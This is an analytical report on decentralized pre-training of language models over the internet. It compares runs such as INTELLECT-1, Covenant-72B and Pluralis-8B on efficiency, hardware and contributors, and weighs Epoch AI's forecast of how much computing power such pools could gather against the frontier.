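In all these experiments the nodes were reliable and waited for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) dropped both conditions. Groups of chips each train a copy of the model and send pieces of it to a central coordinator. The coordinator can update a piece after receiving it from just one group, though it waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, then sends out the result. A group that fails doesn't hold up the rest and can rejoin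 later.

The researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP. They simulated the failures of a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which breaks down once a year on average, so that some chip fails about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even with a system for continuing without the failed chips. Training in eight decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time. On text benchmarks, the model averaged 69.7 with ordinary training and 69.8 with decoupled training. In separate comparisons without this level of failure, the two methods also performed about equally at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters.

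But benchmark averages are less sensitive than loss. A smaller model in the same study, trained with about a twentieth of the compute, scored 60.1 on text. At that rate, wasting a fifth of the compute would lower the score by less than one point, and scores from ordinary training varied by 0.4 points between runs with different failure rates. The experiment rules out a large penalty, but it could easily have missed one the size of what Charles and colleagues measured with 8 nodes.

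After post-training, the decoupled model scored lower than the ordinary one on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). The Decoupled DiLoCo paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo produced a worse model than the ordinary method did, and post-training did not close the gap.

Two smaller tests more closely resemble crowdsourced computing. One mixed two generations of Google's chips, so that the slowest groups ran 18% slower than the fastest, and added some random variation in speed. When the coordinator never waited for slower groups, the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for them recovered nearly all of the loss. In the other test, up to 12 extra groups joined a permanent four for part of the run, to imitate machines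 that are free only at night. This cut training time by up to 38% with no visible loss of quality.

All of this took place on Google's own datacenter network, and a speed difference of 18% is small by the standards of a crowd.

### Agora's tests with unequal and unreliable machines

Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis tested much larger differences between machines. They trained a model of about 1 billion parameters in four pipeline stages, with up to 16 machines in each. The machines all had the same type of GPU, so the researchers slowed some connections until the busiest machine in a stage was processing about ten times as much text as the slowest. Over about 10,000 steps, 87 machines joined and 87 left, but the loss generally followed that of an undisturbed run.

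The loss fell more slowly for a while when the researchers added 36 machines with a delay of 80 milliseconds, the longest delay that Pluralis later allowed in its public run. Some averaging rounds then took more than four minutes, and 7 of the 36 machines dropped out after repeated failures. The 10-to-1 result shows that training can tolerate very unequal workloads, but it does not test a mix of chips with different amounts of memory or different number formats.

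In another run, Avraham and colleagues deliberately made machines fail while they were averaging their weights. Progress nearly stopped between steps 9,000 and 12,000, when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines were completing the rounds, and picked up again as the faulty machines left. The exact threshold is unreliable because it comes from a single run in which the kind and frequency of failures also changed. Pluralis now has a machine shut itself down if it fails two rounds out of three.

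A routing decision did more damage than any of the failures. Each batch passes through the stages twice, forwards to make predictions and backwards to work out the gradient. When a different copy of a stage handled the backward pass, its weights differed slightly from those that had made the prediction. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher than when the same machine handled both passes. That is more than ten times the penalty for 8-node DiLoCo at 2.4 billion parameters. Pluralis fixed the problem by sending each batch back through the same machines.

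### Agora's 63% and its centralized reference

For its public run of an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis divided the tokens processed per second by the GPUs' combined advertised peak speed. The result was 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of capacity, or 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves when training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The pool therefore needs about 1.6 times the advertised capacity to process text at the same rate as the cluster.

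The average combines stages with very different efficiency. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own datacenter machines, which reached 39% and 36% of their peak speed. The five middle stages, which included the outside contributors, reached only 19 to 22%, partly because Pluralis deliberately kept spare machines there to cover departures. Even so, a run that relied on contributors for every stage might well fall below 63%.

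Tokens per second also don't measure how much the model learns from each token. To test this, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster, and its loss was slightly lower than that of the public run. Both runs used the same compression between stages and the same sparse averaging of weights, so the small gap reflects the harm done by slow, failing and departing machines, but not any harm done by compression. The reference run stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, so there is no comparison for the brief disturbance in loss around step 40,000, when many contributors left at once.

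The compression's effect on the model's loss remains uncertain, because Pluralis did not train an uncompressed version of the 12-billion-parameter model. At 1 billion parameters, the compressed model's loss matched that of a centralized run for about 10,000 steps. But the centralized run also used the sparse averaging, and it is unclear from the description whether its model was uncompressed.

Academic groups are working at a similar or smaller scale. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, an old model with a few hundred million parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model across several university sites. They report stable training over real long-distance connections but call the results preliminary. They write that the problems of unequal hardware and unreliable networks "remain unsolved at the scale that democratized training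 requires".

### Would the penalty alone stop a crowd?

Eight-node DiLoCo needs about 1.4 to 1.5 times the compute to reach the same loss, and Agora needs 1.6 times the capacity to process the same text. Multiplying the two gives a rough total of a little over 2 for a small number of copies, though it mixes results from different systems. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a factor of 2.2 amounts to a delay of about six months. If Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes replaces the DiLoCo figure, the total would be nearly 10 and the delay about 17 months. At that growth rate, the thousandfold difference in compute that Epoch AI found between pooled runs and the frontier amounts to a delay of more than four years.

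The penalty alone would therefore not stop a crowd with enough machines from staying only a year or two behind the frontier. Matching the frontier would be considerably more expensive, because the crowd would need at least twice the labs' computing power. But all these measurements come from models of at most 10 billion parameters and training runs of about 3 × 10²² FLOP or less, and frontier runs are thousands of times larger.

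The number of copies is the biggest uncertainty. Pluralis stopped at 16 copies of its last stage, even though that stage was slowing the whole pipeline and more machines would have sped it up. It expected extra copies to drift apart and slow learning by more than the added speed would make up for. A pool can get around this by giving each copy more computing power. For methods such as SparseLoCo, in which every participant holds the whole model, that means recruiting owners of large servers or whole clusters.

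## Completed runs: who took part and whose hardware they used

Organizers have recruited contributors by asking either for a few powerful servers or for many single graphics cards. Four pre-training runs make up most of the record and provide a fairly direct test of the sceptics' prediction that pooled training would end up on datacenter GPUs.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
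|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | late 2024 | 2025 | results published 2026 | 14 May to 23 June 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Participants at one time | up to 14 nodes | not stated | 16.9 on average, capped at 20 | about 60 outside nodes, plus 44 of Pluralis's own |
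| Admission rule | whitelisted | whitelisted | permissionless | permissionless |
| Hardware needed per node | 8 H100s | not stated | at least 8 B200s | one approved GPU with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM |

The FLOP figures for the first three runs come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, while Pluralis measured the figure for its own run. The details of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience come mostly from Lidin and colleagues, who compared both with their own Covenant-72B.

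### Servers by invitation

INTELLECT-1 ran on at most 14 nodes at once, each a server with eight H100s, for a maximum of 112 GPUs. Prime Intellect decided who could join. At launch, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, members of the public could take part only by renting H100s selected by Prime Intellect on the company's own platform, for about $20 an hour. It is unclear whether that price was for one H100 or a server of eight, but a server is more likely given H100 rental prices at the time. If so, 14 servers would have cost about $6,700 a day.

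People contributed to INTELLECT-1 by paying for time on machines in somebody else's datacenter, so they did not need to own a GPU. Prime Intellect intended to accept people's own hardware later. The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* reports that the run used machines in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that when it finished, the company was still building a system to let anyone contribute securely.

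This fits the sceptics' prediction about as closely as possible, but it also fits what Prime Intellect had proposed. Its 2024 post was about small clusters and spare cloud servers, and Fortune reported that the platform it launched that April pooled surplus capacity from clusters around the world. INTELLECT-1 provides little evidence about idle home computers because nobody tried to use them.

Less is known about Consilience 40B. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes it as the largest distributed pre-training run up to then, by both parameters and tokens, but does not say how many people took part or what machines they used. They most likely used datacenter servers, since Nous had planned to start with people who had access to datacenters and it whitelisted the participants. The model's size also makes this likely. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 80 gigabytes,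 which would fill an H100's memory and leave no room for gradients.

The training method also favoured nodes with good connections. Consilience used DeMo, an optimizer that compresses what the nodes send but exchanges it at every step, whereas INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged data only every 100 steps. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes how nodes on the same network can send only the sign of each compressed number, plus or minus, which cuts messages to less than a third of their size. Even so, slow nodes are harder to accommodate when they must exchange data at every step than when they do so every half hour.

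### Covenant-72B let strangers in, if they had eight B200s

Covenant AI dropped the whitelist for Covenant-72B, making the run permissionless. Participants still needed a server with at least eight B200s, a newer and faster datacenter chip than the H100, and some brought more. Hardly any private individual has such a machine at home.

An organizer who lets strangers in needs some other way to keep out bad work. Covenant AI's system, Gauntlet, relies on a validator, a program that checks what peers submit. In each round the validator does the following:

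1. It runs quick checks on every peer, for instance that the peer is online and working from the current version of the model.
2. For a sample of peers, it applies each one's update to the model and measures how far the loss falls on a small batch of text.
3. It repeats the measurement on text that the peer was supposed to train on and on text that it was not. If the update helps more with the other text, the peer has probably copied somebody's work or skipped its own, and gets a negative score.
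4. It adds the results to a running ranking and picks the updates that will count, up to 20 of them.

The software also scales each update against the median size, so that one faulty or hostile peer cannot outweigh the others. Peers are registered on a blockchain called Bittensor and earn rewards for useful work.

On average, 24.4 peers were active in a round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. The rest were reserves or had submitted updates that failed the checks. Covenant AI wanted some reserves so that a replacement would be ready whenever a peer dropped out. But 31% of the active peers' updates went unused, which means about 1.44 servers were running for every one whose work went into the model. The run's 94.5% utilization figure doesn't account for this.

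Nobody outside the project seems to know who these peers were. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities on the blockchain over the run. They treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But there could also have been far fewer than 70 participants, because a company with five servers could register five identities and do honest work with each, and nothing in the description of Gauntlet would stop it.

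It is also unknown whether the peers owned their servers or rented them. Renting would make sense because someone who can hire eight B200s by the hour can join when the reward is worth more than the rent and leave when it isn't. Lidin and colleagues say the rewards encouraged new participants to join quickly when others left, which is easier for people who rent machines than for those who have to buy and install them. However, a cloud company with unsold servers could join just as quickly. In both cases the machines would be in a datacenter, so the answer matters for who profited but not for the sceptics' prediction about hardware.

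Covenant AI could not always attract enough participants, even though they were paid. At one point it had too few peers to reach the planned number of tokens on schedule, so the organizers lengthened the run by holding the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant for 13,500 steps instead of lowering it as planned. That stretch lasted about a week, at about 21 minutes for every 30 steps.

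The peers also relied on a single company, the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, whose cloud storage they used to exchange updates. This let them avoid connecting to one another directly and allowed the validator to inspect every update first. Another storage company could presumably do the same job, but an outage at Cloudflare would have stopped every peer at once.

### Pluralis-8B and the single graphics card

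Pluralis-8B is the strongest counterexample to the sceptics. Pluralis asked for one GPU per node and accepted consumer and workstation cards, plus the L40S, which is the datacenter version of a workstation card. Avraham and colleagues say they turned away the big datacenter chips to test the system under the hardest conditions and to show that it does not depend on datacenter hardware.

Over 40 days, 330 outside nodes took part. Gaming cards (Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090) made up 55% of them, the L40S 22%, and two workstation cards, the RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000, 23%. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. About 61 were online at a time for roughly 34 days, so the average stay was about three days. The pool still processed a steady 170,000 tokens per second, apart from two brief drops. One happened when a middle stage lost much of its computing power, and the other when too few of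 the programs that feed text into the pipeline were running.

A new machine could not contribute immediately, because the model had changed while the machine was downloading its part. For the first 400 steps, it received the other machines' averaged weights without influencing them. For the next 100, it processed real text, but its results still did not count. At about 50 seconds a step, this took nearly seven hours, or around a tenth of an average stay. A machine that already had nearly current weights could skip the wait, but outside contributors seldom did. Avraham and colleagues saw no jumps in the loss when new machines finished this process.

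The Pluralis-8B run showed that, contrary to what sceptics claimed, pre-training over the internet does not require datacenter chips, at least for a model of this size. It does not refute Ege Erdil's claim that training frontier models on ordinary computers is "almost impossible". Pluralis-8B used about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did in 2024.

### How much of the pool was Pluralis's own

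The 330 outside nodes never ran the whole model. They could join only the five middle stages, which held 20 of the 32 layers. Pluralis ran the first stage on 8 machines of its own and the last on 16, and kept 4 in each middle stage. Avraham and colleagues give the combined peak speed of every stage in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second), but not how much of it was Pluralis's. The following estimate is derived from their figures:

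1. The first stage had 4,030 TFLOP/s on 8 machines, or 504 each. The last had 8,061 on 16 machines, which is also 504 each. This is the rated speed of one RTX PRO 6000.
2. If Pluralis used the same card in the middle stages, its 20 machines there added about 10,080 TFLOP/s.
3. Pluralis's total was then 4,030 + 8,061 + 10,080 ≈ 22,170 TFLOP/s.
4. The whole pool had 39,749 TFLOP/s, so Pluralis supplied about 56% of it.

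The second step is an assumption. If the middle-stage machines had been L40S cards, at 362 TFLOP/s, the share would be 49%. But the original assumption leaves about 17,580 TFLOP/s for the other 60 or so contributors, an average of 293 each, which is plausible for a mixture of L40S and workstation cards with slower gaming cards.

Pluralis's share was larger when measured by work done, because GPUs in the first and last stages were much busier than those in the middle. Multiplying each stage's capacity by its measured utilization gives about 10,060 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic for the pool, with 44% of it in the first and last stages. If Pluralis's machines in the middle stages did work in proportion to their capacity, the company performed about 65% of the arithmetic. It had also trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps, which brings its share of the whole run to roughly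 two-thirds.

On these figures, the contributors together delivered about 3,550 TFLOP/s of useful work. Each machine in Pluralis's first or last stage delivered about 185 TFLOP/s, so about 19 more such machines would have replaced all 60 contributors. The comparison is a little unfair to the contributors, because some of the middle-stage machines were deliberate spares and Pluralis was trying to test a system rather than save money. Still, the run is not evidence that a crowd can supply more computing power than a small company can rent.

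Pluralis's datacenter machines were also the only ones that averaged the weights across copies of a stage. Every machine sent its weights to them, and they calculated the averages and sent them back. If a contributor's machine had done this and left halfway through, every copy would have missed part of the update. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

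Pluralis may be able to hand more of the work to contributors in a later run. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, its latest compression method roughly halved the size of the first stage, making it about as easy to run as a middle stage. The last stage is heavier because it has to score every word in the vocabulary, but that extra work becomes a smaller share of the total as models grow. In the completed run, though, a contributor's gaming card could do useful work only because faster, more reliable machines ran both ends of the pipeline.

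### Were the contributors' machines at home?

At least half of the contributor nodes were probably in servers or very large workstations. The median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, and some had 2 terabytes. A typical home PC has between 16 and 64 gigabytes, and most ordinary motherboards cannot take half a terabyte. This doesn't mean that each contributor had such a machine, since one server can hold several graphics cards, and each card would count as a node with the whole server's memory.

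The connections were also better than an average household's. The median download speed was 703 Mbit/s, the fastest was 7.7 Gbit/s, and the median delay was 28 milliseconds. This is partly because Pluralis set entry rules on speed and delay.

The mix of cards also changed during the run. The table compares the machines online in late May with those online in late June.

| Card | Late May | Late June |
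|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 32% | 9% |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 17% | 31% |
| L40S (server) | 29% | 35% |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 17% | 23% |

Gaming cards fell from about 49% of the machines online to 40%, and the L40S became the most common model. Pluralis describes the nodes as "predominantly consumer GPUs", counting every node that took part at any time and treating workstation cards as consumer hardware. The L40S made up a larger share of the machines online than of all nodes that took part, so those machines stayed longer than average, as one would expect of servers. They also accounted for half of the nodes with delays under 20 milliseconds and none of those above 60. The L40S nodes processed the most text, at 108 batches a minute against 95 for the RTX PRO 6000, which has a much higher rated speed.

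This is good evidence that contributors used server hardware, but weaker evidence that they rented it. A university laboratory might own a rack of L40S cards and lend it out at night. Online marketplaces also rent out gaming cards, so an RTX 4090 isn't necessarily in a home computer. Avraham and colleagues do not say how many contributors rented. They do say that an outage at a compute provider is one possible cause of the sudden loss of many nodes around step 40,000, which would make sense only if many contributors were using the same provider.

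Roughly 72% of the pool's capacity was in datacenters. This estimate adds Pluralis's 56% to the 16% from contributor nodes with an L40S, of which there were about 18 in late May, at 362 TFLOP/s each. The true figure would be higher if some of the gaming and workstation cards were also rented.

The sceptics' prediction looks even stronger when all the runs are taken together. Outside contributors did about a third of the computation for Pluralis-8B, or 10²² FLOP. The three runs whose hardware is known used 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so the Pluralis outsiders' gaming cards, workstations and L40S servers supplied less than 2% of it. Almost all the rest ran on H100s, B200s or Pluralis's cloud machines.

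### More volunteers than places

Pluralis had no trouble finding volunteers. It admitted at most 60 contributors at a time and reached that limit within two days. During the run, 612 clients, counted by internet address, tried to join, and Pluralis admitted 208 of them at some point. Its server rejected 3.3 million requests, but these were mostly repeated attempts by the same clients, since only tens of clients sent the 100,000 or so requests received on a typical day. The server rejected 89% of the requests because the run was full, and most of the rest because they were malformed.

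It is less clear how much these people wanted to take part. Those who got in had typically waited 5.8 hours, and a tenth of them waited two days or more. But those who never got in gave up after a median of 8 minutes, a quarter of them after a single request. Internet addresses are also an imperfect count of people, especially if some rented several machines. Pluralis thanks 176 operators for the 330 nodes, almost two each. The demand was real, but it came from hundreds of people, whereas Folding@home once had 2 million devices.

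Sixty contributors across five stages makes 12 per stage, and Pluralis's own four machines per stage brought the total to 16 copies of each. Sixteen was also Pluralis's limit for the last stage, because the copies drifted apart. It could not have used all the applicants without changing the design, for instance by splitting a larger model into more stages. Covenant AI, by contrast, had room for 20 peers and at times had too few. Entry requirements probably explain much of the difference. Hundreds of people could get a 24-gigabyte card to try a free experiment, but far fewer could get an eight-B200 server, even with rewards on offer.

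### CrowdGPT, a project for home computers

None of the four main runs shows what a crowd of ordinary home PCs can do. CrowdGPT, a small community project, is trying to find out. Its *Crowd-v1* page describes a model with about 658 million parameters that participants download and train together. (The page also says 502 million, but the dimensions it lists imply the larger number.) The project released the model in 2026 with random weights, as a common starting point, and warns that the model cannot write coherent text until people train it.

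The model is small enough for the purpose. At 12 bytes per parameter, training needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, plus working space, which many gaming cards have. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/600 of the compute for Pluralis-8B. Eight gaming cards that each sustained 30 TFLOP/s could do this in two and a half days if they lost no time on communication.

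The model's page showed 712 downloads in a month, but downloads are not evidence that anybody contributed computing power. The model is a starting point with random weights, so it is little evidence of what home computers can do together. Its size does show how much the popular picture of crowdsourced training differs from the runs that have produced large models.

### Donated, rewarded and rented

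"Rented" describes who owns a machine, while "donated" and "rewarded" describe why it is in the run, though people often use the three terms as alternatives. Contributors to INTELLECT-1 rented GPUs and donated the time on them. Covenant-72B's peers worked for rewards, on machines they may have rented or owned. Avraham and colleagues describe no payment for Pluralis-8B, only a public dashboard that showed contributors their score and rank. Some may have hoped for a reward later, because Pluralis's long-term plan is for the contributors to a model to share in its value.

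When someone donates time on a gaming PC that would otherwise be unused, the project gains computing power that was not for sale, whereas a frontier lab could have rented the same server that a project rents. Rewards can bring in either kind, depending on whether they persuade people to connect their own machines, buy new ones or rent existing ones. Gensyn's and Long's hopes of outgrowing the largest companies depend on new machines. The completed runs provide little evidence of that so far, since much of their hardware was, or could have been, rented from existing datacenters.

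Advocates can reply that renting from many providers still spreads control. When a developer trains in one company's datacenter, that company can raise the price, refuse the customer or switch off the machines on a government's orders. If the same run uses 20 servers from 20 providers, a refusal by one removes a twentieth of the computing power, and another provider can replace it. Such replacement can work in practice, since peers left throughout the Covenant-72B run and others took their place without stopping it.

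The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim in the title of Brukhman's article, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*. It also requires the providers to be independent of one another. According to Tom's Guide, contributors to INTELLECT-1 rented through a single platform, whose owner chose the GPUs. Covenant-72B's peers may have been 20 companies or several customers of the same cloud, and all of them exchanged their work through Cloudflare. The organizers of INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B name only Nvidia GPUs.

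## Trends and comparisons: how much computing power a crowd could gather

The main pooled runs used tens of servers or about a hundred graphics cards. Clark puts Covenant-72B at roughly 160 chips, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for a modern frontier model. Whether a crowd can make up the difference depends on how fast the pools are growing and how much hardware their organizers could attract. Epoch AI's December 2025 forecast is the most detailed attempt to estimate both.

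### Epoch AI's forecast

At the time, the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had used about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI calls this a 1,000-fold gap, which is about right for the top of the range. Grok 4 used about 8,000 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, the run at the bottom of the range.

But pooled runs were growing faster. By Epoch AI's count they had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew 5-fold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year and close after

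ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 5.0 years.

Epoch AI estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, which is consistent with a compute gap of about 2,000 times. Consilience 40B's training compute, 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, was about 1,700 times smaller than Grok 4's. Either way, the pools would match the frontier labs' compute at the end of 2030 or in 2031 if they kept growing at this rate, but Epoch AI doubts that they can find enough hardware to do so. Even with equal compute, their model would be somewhat worse because of the efficiency penalty.

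The 20-fold annual growth rate is uncertain. A 600,000-fold increase takes 4.4 years at that rate, but if it took a full five years, the rate was only 14-fold a year, which would delay parity until 2032. Growth also started from a tiny base. Dividing 6 × 10²³ by 600,000 gives 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one gaming card sustaining 30 TFLOP/s could do in about nine hours. Growing from one card's work to that of a hundred datacenter chips is much easier than growing by the same factor again.

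### Folding@home, Bitcoin and the world's AI chips

To estimate how large a pool could become, Epoch AI looked at the biggest volunteer computing project, the biggest cryptocurrency network and the world's stock of AI chips. The table compares some of them on one scale.

| Source of computing power | FLOP/s | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.9 × 10¹⁵ | 7.7 × 10²² | 1/6,500 |
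| Covenant-72B | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²³ | about 1/840 |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1/24 |
| Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 times |

The Covenant-72B figure is much lower than Epoch AI's, which credits the same network with 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It follows from the settings that Lidin and colleagues report:

1. Each peer processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step for 30 steps, or 11.8 million tokens a round.
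2. With 16.9 peers contributing on average, that makes 199 million tokens.
3. At 6 operations per parameter per token, a round took 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
4. A round lasted 20 minutes plus 70 seconds, so the average speed was about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

The peers would have finished the run in six days at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but at the lower speed it takes about 81 days. The network was therefore about 4,000 times slower than the Atlanta datacenter, not 300 times slower as in Epoch AI's comparison.

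Folding@home is the best evidence that ordinary people will lend computers on a large scale. At its peak it was faster than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined, and 100 days at that speed would be enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. But the peak came in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when volunteers had an unusually strong reason to help, and the calculation assumes they would sustain it for all 100 days. It also assumes that training would run as fast as the protein simulations did. Training could be slower because it requires far more communication between computers, or faster because it uses less precise arithmetic, which modern GPUs do more quickly.

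The typical Folding@home device was also weak. If all 2 million had been running at the peak, they would have averaged 1.2 TFLOP/s each, while the GPUs in Pluralis-8B averaged about 85 TFLOP/s of useful work. Most of the Folding@home devices could not have joined a run like Pluralis-8B, though today's volunteers would have better hardware.

Bitcoin pays people to contribute computing power, and Epoch AI estimates that it has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The estimate multiplies the network's speed by a mining company's stated cost per unit of added capacity. The same money would buy an AI datacenter of roughly a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

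Mining equipment cannot train models, so the $30 billion is only a guide to how much strangers might be persuaded to spend. Long's comparison, which used electricity, is also weaker when measured in dollars. At the efficiency that Epoch AI's source assumed, Bitcoin's machines draw about 14 gigawatts, but the same money would buy only about one gigawatt of AI hardware. Mining sites are also cheaper to build. The mining company budgeted $750,000 per megawatt for its sites, while Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts AI datacenters at about $12 million per megawatt, excluding chips.

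Miners bought their machines because the rewards were worth more than the cost. A training network would need rewards on a similar scale, and existing networks offer far less. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), by BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells services to blockchain developers, reports that a 20 to 28% fall in the price of Bittensor's token in April 2026 cut the total value of the tokens by $650 million to $900 million. All the tokens in circulation were therefore worth a little over $3 billion before the fall, about a tenth of the value of Bitcoin's hardware. Investors would have to value such a network much more highly for its rewards to pay for $30 billion of machines.

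The world's total stock of AI chips gives the most generous estimate of the computing power a crowd could gather. In late 2025 that stock was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and the largest datacenters each held the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half.

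A pool would need about 240,000 H100s, or 1.5% of the 2025 stock, to match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days. This assumes that each H100 runs at 24% of its advertised peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same efficiency that Pluralis-8B's machines reached.

But a chip that OpenAI is not using is rarely idle. Cloud companies bought most of these chips to rent them out, and a pool would have to pay the market price. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos is developing a rival to Covenant AI's method, puts the rent of a server with eight B200s at about $50 an hour in mid-2026 in *Orion-100B*. At that price, Covenant-72B's 24 active servers would have cost about $2.4 million over 81 days, and a run the size of Grok 4 would cost about $2.5 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive known training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The two figures aren't fully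 comparable, since Poleg spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life, while a rental price includes the cloud company's profit, which a lab that owns its machines doesn't pay.

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that pools could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that slightly longer runs would bring the increase in compute per model to 50- to 5,000-fold. It says this allows three to six years of growth at the current rate. But runs are growing 20-fold a year, and at that rate a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Three to six years fits growth of 4-fold a year, so Epoch AI may have used the rate at which the gap closes instead of the rate at which the runs grow.

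The correction strengthens the case against parity, because the pools would reach their limits sooner. After 1.3 years, a pool the size of Folding@home could train with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the frontier would have reached 4 × 10²⁷, about 200 times as much. After 2.8 years, a pool as well equipped as Bitcoin would still have only a sixteenth of the frontier's training compute.

### Growth since the forecast

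Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, used 8 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier. That is an annual rate of

8^(12/15) ≈ 5.3.

Over that period, the record for pooled training grew about as fast as the frontier usually does, and the gap did not close. The growth rate depends on which dates are used. Templar, the Covenant AI project behind the run, launched it on September 12, 2025, about 11 months after INTELLECT-1 began. Measured between those start dates, the record grew almost 10-fold a year, still half of Epoch AI's rate. Two runs are also too few to establish a trend.

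Since then, several projects have announced larger models, but none of those with published figures has used more compute. Headlines usually give the number of parameters, but estimating the compute used in a run also requires knowing the amount of training text.

Orion-100B is the clearest example. Cruz describes it as the largest language-model pre-training run yet conducted over the open internet, and its 100 billion parameters exceed Covenant-72B's. But Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so it used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. The run used 48 rented A100s, an older datacenter chip, in five American datacenters, and processed about 9,000 tokens per second. At that speed, training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take seven years. Cruz says the run was meant to show that the system works at this size,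 and the run does support that.

Covenant-72B was trained on Subnet 3, a part of the Bittensor network. After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, the developers who took over the subnet announced a trillion-parameter run for May, as BlockEden.xyz reported. That summer they completed a much smaller model, with 8.6 billion parameters, which Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes. It came out of a 70-day competition in which participants trained separately, each starting from the current best model. A challenger replaced that model only if tests showed a clear improvement.

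This kind of competition needs hardly any communication during training, but it wastes a lot of work. Only 203 of the 2,163 challenges succeeded, so more than 90% of the submitted models contributed nothing directly to the result. Dendrite Holdings doesn't report the total compute, and participants chose their own hardware and training time, so we can't place the run on the same scale.

The successor has 110 billion parameters, but greyAll released it untrained in August 2026, with random weights (*Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*). It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 7.3 billion of its parameters for each token, so matching Covenant-72B's training compute would take about 11 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on.

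Other claims are harder to assess. In the cryptocurrency news column *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports that a developer at the computing network Chutes trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four machines connected by the internet. This was a demonstration, and Victor does not say how much text the model was trained on. 0G, a blockchain company, promotes a 107-billion-parameter experiment as a rival to Covenant-72B, but in its own comparison the company describes its project as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a finished model.

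Gensyn may have more hardware than any of them. It claimed capacity equivalent to more than 5,000 H100s when its network opened in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. If those GPUs all worked on one model for 100 days at 24% of their peak speed, they could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times Covenant-72B's total. But the network is a marketplace for many separate jobs, and owners who list machines there have not committed them to a single run.

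If Covenant-72B still holds the record in December 2026, the largest pooled run has grown 8-fold in two years, or less than 3-fold a year. Growth of 20-fold a year from INTELLECT-1 would have produced a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by now, 50 times the size of Covenant-72B. An unpublished run could raise the growth rate, but it would have to be about that large to restore the old trend. The compute figures available by July 2026 did not support Brukhman's claim that month that decentralized training was closing the gap faster than either the United States or China.

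### The frontier in late 2026

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the gap to it remains about 1,000-fold.

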